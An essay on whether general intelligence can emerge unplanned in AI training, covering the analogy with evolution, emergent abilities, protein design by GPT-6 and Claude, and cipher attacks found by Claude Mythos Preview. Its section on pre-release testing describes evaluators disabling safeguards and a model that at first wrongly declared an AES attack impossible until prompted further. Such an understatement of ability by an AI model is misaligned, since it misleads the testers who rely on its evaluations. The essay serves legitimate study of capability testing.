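Natural selection produced human intelligence without aiming for it, however hard the step from ape to human was. Some people infer that general intelligence could also arise unplanned when developers train a machine. Others infer the opposite from the record of evolutionary algorithms.

### Two inferences from evolution

The first inference has four premises:

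1. Evolution did not aim at general intelligence.
2. Evolution produced it anyway.
3. Machine training is at least as strong a search as evolution, in the respects that matter.
4. Training tasks reward broad competence, as the environments of human ancestors did.

If all four hold, general intelligence could appear in training without anyone planning it. The first two are secure, so the argument depends on the other two.

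The third premise is false if measured by computation, since even the largest known training runs use far less than Cotra's estimate for the evolution of animals. But training gets more out of each operation, because gradient descent finds a slope for every weight at once and developers keep what the network has learned. Nobody can calculate whether this efficiency makes up for the smaller amount of computation.

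The two searches also do different amounts of the design work. Natural selection shaped neurons, the rules by which they learn, and the drives that guide learning, whereas gradient descent only adjusts the weights of a network that people designed. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* divides the analogy into three parts: an automated search finds a program, the search does most of the designing, and the program is generally intelligent without further help from the search. Byrnes expects the development of AGI to lack at least one of these. If people supply the learning rule, as they have so far, a weaker search may be enough, but any general intelligence that results is less of an accident because people supplied something that evolution had to find.

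The fourth premise fails for most of the training people have done. Carr's formula rewards one number, and POET's obstacle courses reward walking. Text prediction may be an exception.

Researchers have run evolutionary algorithms since the 1960s without producing general intelligence, which could instead suggest that it is unlikely to arise by accident. The usual reply is that these programs used little computation and had narrow tasks. Even the largest worlds simulated by Bejjani and colleagues took only about ten hours each on one graphics card. If ten thousand laboratories had completed such a run every day for 60 years, the agents' networks would have performed about 10²⁴ operations in all. Cotra's figure is about 10¹⁷ times higher.

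Experiments this small would almost certainly have failed even if general intelligence evolves easily given nature's resources. But their size doesn't explain why Tierra and the first version of POET stalled with computation to spare, so the record is evidence against general intelligence appearing in programs like those. It is little evidence about richer tasks, larger networks or other methods of training.

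### How predicting text rewards many skills

A language model learns first by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error on each token is

−log₂ p

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives an error of 1 bit, and one in a hundred gives 6.6 bits. Training lowers the average.

The formula has no term for any skill, but many skills reduce the error. Predicting what follows "The capital of Finland is" requires some knowledge of geography, and predicting what follows "17 + 25 =" requires arithmetic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective novel that ends just as the detective is about to name the culprit. Predicting that name well requires following the plot.

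Training can favor a skill even if it is rarely used. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000 and raises the probability of the right token from one in a hundred to one half. It reduces the prediction loss by 5.6 bits each time, or 0.00056 bits per token on average. Over ten trillion tokens of text, it would improve a billion predictions. Each training step uses only a sample of the text, which adds noise, much as genetic drift does in evolution, but a small advantage that recurs so often can still shape the weights.

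All these skills also have to share one set of weights, so a procedure that helps with many kinds of text, such as keeping track of who did what, is more useful than a trick that works for one topic. This is a good reason to expect some generality, although models also memorize a great deal.

Training on text rewards a wider range of skills, including algebra, than ancestral environments did, so the fourth premise holds on breadth. But the text is this broad because people who were already generally intelligent wrote it. Language models are therefore good evidence that a simple objective can produce skills nobody specified, but much weaker evidence that it could do so if no one already had those skills.

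### Learning from examples in a prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. If a prompt lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model continues with the French translation of the fourth.

Researchers had trained networks to learn in this way on purpose. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter and two colleagues used gradient descent to produce a network that could learn new mathematical functions while its weights stayed fixed. In language models, the ability came from text prediction alone. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, reported that a model trained only to predict text could attempt to translate and summarize. Adding "TL;DR:" after an article prompted a summary, though usually not a very good one.

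GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion weights. Tom Brown and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that, after seeing some worked examples, it added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers about 80 per cent of the time. A version with 13 billion weights solved only about half of the two-digit problems. The researchers searched the training text for their three-digit additions and found fewer than 1 per cent of them, so the model had not simply memorized the answers. OpenAI's researchers hoped for abilities like these but had not trained either model separately on addition or on learning from examples.

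Whether in-context learning appears seems to depend on the training data. In the 2022 paper *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained small networks to label handwritten characters. The networks learned from examples in the prompt when the same character came up several times in a short stretch and when the data included many rare characters. Natural language has both properties. For example, an unusual surname may appear often in one novel but hardly ever in other books. When the data had few characters, spread evenly, the networks stored the labels in their weights instead. Similarly, learning stayed useful to Belew's simulated organisms when the right answer kept changing.

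### The dispute over emergent abilities

Two-digit addition seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, and if extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training used about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply.

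Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jumps came mainly from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the chance per token raised to the tenth power:

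| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

When a test gives no partial credit, a model whose accuracy per token rises from 50 to 70 per cent appears to make no progress, while an equal rise from 79 to 99 per cent looks like a leap. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, its scores rose smoothly with size. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the apparent leaps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring methods that give no partial credit.

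A jump in a score need not reflect a jump inside the model, but many abilities are useful only when the whole answer is right. For example, a cipher attack that gets nine of its ten steps right doesn't recover the key. Scoring may also not explain every jump. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that performance on some tests stayed at chance until the model's prediction error fell below a certain level, even with smoother scores.

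Smooth progress helps people foresee an ability only if somebody measures that progress beforehand, which requires knowing what to measure. Developers can predict a model's average error well, as OpenAI did when it forecast GPT-4's from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation, but particular abilities are harder to forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho examined earlier results and found that scores on particular tasks improved in the expected regular way in only 39 per cent of cases. Small changes in the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely.

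Chance may also play a part. Also in 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many small networks of each size, varying only their random starting points. On some tasks, one network learned the skill while another of the same size didn't, much as some of the Avida populations evolved EQU and others didn't. The proportion that succeeded changed gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden jump. Developers of the largest models can rarely afford to repeat a full training run to check whether a jump was due to chance.

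### Protein design

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that general-purpose models could design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. Proteins are chains of chemical units called amino acids, whose order helps determine the shape the chain folds into. "Intrinsic" here means that the model designs the protein without using specialized biology models, though its training may still have included information about proteins.

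For the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed shapes for small proteins meant to attach to five targets. A specialized model then proposed the amino acids, and other models helped choose which candidates to make. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 candidates attached to their targets, including 18 for one target and only one for another. In a second test, GPT-6.2 chose the amino acids itself for shapes it was given, and 123 of 296 designs worked.

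Memorised training data could explain some of these results, although 38 of the 123 successful sequences matched the original protein at only 30 to 50 per cent of positions, and some of the shapes were unpublished. But OpenAI has not disclosed what biology data it trained on, which makes it hard to separate memory from understanding, according to HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功*. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* also reports that some scientists suspect some results reproduce the training data.

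An outside test gives a partial answer. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave models the beginning of a little-studied bacterial protein and asked for the next amino acid, then repeated the question with the protein shuffled. The 668 proteins came from 167 families of unknown function, each with at most three papers about it. A model trained only on prose about biology should do equally badly on real and shuffled proteins.

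| Model | Accuracy on real proteins minus accuracy on shuffled ones |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 percentage points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.4 |

Fable 5.2 scored far higher than the results of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would have suggested. Tu concludes that the latest Claude models' training data included protein sequences on a large scale. The models did better on protein families with more known members, as models trained only on protein sequences do, and they succeeded even with families that no paper had discussed. If Tu is right, this apparent emergent ability came from a change in the data and not just from greater general ability.

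The GPT-6.2 models showed no sign of such training, so OpenAI's result is the better candidate for an ability that nobody targeted. It is still uncertain, because Tu's test would not detect training on protein shapes or design exercises, and OpenAI had already deliberately trained another model, GPT-4b micro, on protein data for a project with the company Retro Biosciences.

Claude had reached a similar result by a different method three months earlier. It designed proteins that attached to 14 of 15 targets, with success rates of about 22 to 35 per cent. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) explains that Claude did this by directing specialized models that protein designers already used. Its prompt contained about 30,000 tokens of guidance on which tools to use, how to filter the designs and what could go wrong. The general ability to follow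 instructions and run software was enough once people had supplied the expertise and the tools.

### Attacks on ciphers

Cryptography offers a cleaner case, because the results were new and the model could not have copied them from its training data. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found by Claude Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but in about 60 hours the model found an unexploited symmetry in the mathematics behind it. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The researcher supervising the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on organizing the work.

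The other attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, weakened to 7 of its usual 10 rounds of scrambling. The model sped up the best earlier attack by a factor of 200 to 800. Neither result threatened any system in use.

Anthropic presents the attacks as an application of the same abilities that let its models do research-level mathematics. It says that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. When it launched Mythos Preview, it made a stronger claim about a related skill, finding and exploiting flaws in software. It wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the skill had followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is believable, since breaking software uses much the same knowledge as writing it. But "not explicitly" is a narrow denial, because Anthropic had deliberately trained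 the skills from which hacking followed. Outsiders also cannot inspect the training data to check the claim.

### Whether this was an accident

An obvious objection to calling these abilities accidental is that the laboratories wanted general ability. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI stated that its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and that it would try to build it. OpenAI made GPT-3 larger than GPT-2 because it expected a larger model to do more things. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models directly on mathematics, programming and long tasks. At every stage, developers kept the methods that made models more broadly useful, something natural selection never did.

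The objection succeeds against the claim that language models became general by accident, meaning that no one intended it. Parts of the method were developed for narrower purposes. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, came from a 2017 paper on machine translation. But abilities in fields such as chemistry came only after people noticed the design's promise, trained it on broader text and paid for increasingly large versions.

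The objection is less successful against particular abilities. Someone can want a model to be good at everything without having heard of HAWK. The two questions have different answers in different cases:

| Case | Did anyone seek general ability? | Did anyone seek this particular ability? |
|---|---|---|
| People learning algebra | No | No |
| Mythos Preview exploiting software flaws | Yes | Not explicitly, according to Anthropic |
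| GPT-6.2 designing proteins | Yes | Unknown |
| Fable 5.2 predicting protein sequences | Yes | Probably, given Tu's evidence about its training data |
| GPT-4b micro designing proteins | No | Yes |

Only people have "no" in both columns. Nobody has reported an unplanned general intelligence in a machine, such as a weather-forecasting program that turned out to be able to learn chess and law.

Language models weaken the inference from the failures of evolutionary algorithms. They show that training can produce a general ability without people designing, or even listing, its parts, but not that such an ability appears when developers are aiming for something else.

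### Testing models before release

Specific unplanned abilities are common enough to be a practical problem. Developers of general systems expect them to be general, but no list of tests can cover everything such a system might do. Anthropic and its academic partners built CryptanalysisBench, which tests how well models break ciphers, in the same project that found the attacks. It can track this ability in later models, but it came too late to warn anyone of the ability's first appearance.

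Testers can find unplanned abilities early by checking areas where an ability would be dangerous, whether or not they expect it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a mid-2026 test of an OpenAI model that included running protein-design software, several months before OpenAI announced that its models could design proteins unaided. OpenAI's biological content filters were off during the test, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. OpenAI likewise removed GPT-6 Astra's usual safeguards to test how well it could exploit known software flaws. Astra scored 100 per cent on one set of problems, compared with 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

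Turning off safeguards is not always enough to reveal what a model can do. In the AES project, the model's first runs ended with statements that the cipher was too well studied to attack. A tester who stopped there would have recorded that the model lacked the ability. A researcher then wrote that models tend to think such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting. After several more messages of encouragement and about a billion tokens of output, the model produced an attack. Two researchers needed almost a month to convince themselves it was correct. Few tests before release are likely to last that long or cost the roughly $100,000 that Anthropic spent on each attack.

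Rare successes cause a similar difficulty. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts on average, a test with 100 attempts has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. A test needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Users of a popular model may make that many attempts within minutes of its release.

A model's abilities also depend on its tools. One that cannot design a protein on its own may do it with the right software and a long prompt, as Claude did in August. Testers therefore have to test a model with the tools people are likely to give it, and repeat the tests when better tools appear. High scores don't necessarily lead to harm. Epoch AI reports the observation that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests, yet its release caused no catastrophe.

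Testing for unplanned general intelligence would mean checking whether systems that nobody meant to be general can learn unfamiliar tasks, rather than whether they are skilled at dangerous ones. The case for testing every narrow system this way is weak, because none is known to have become general and many designs leave little room for it. POET's walkers, for example, can only move their legs, so they could not answer a question about chess even if their networks had learned the game. The test makes more sense for a large network that was trained on varied data and can take in and produce many kinds of information, even if its developers intended it for a single job.
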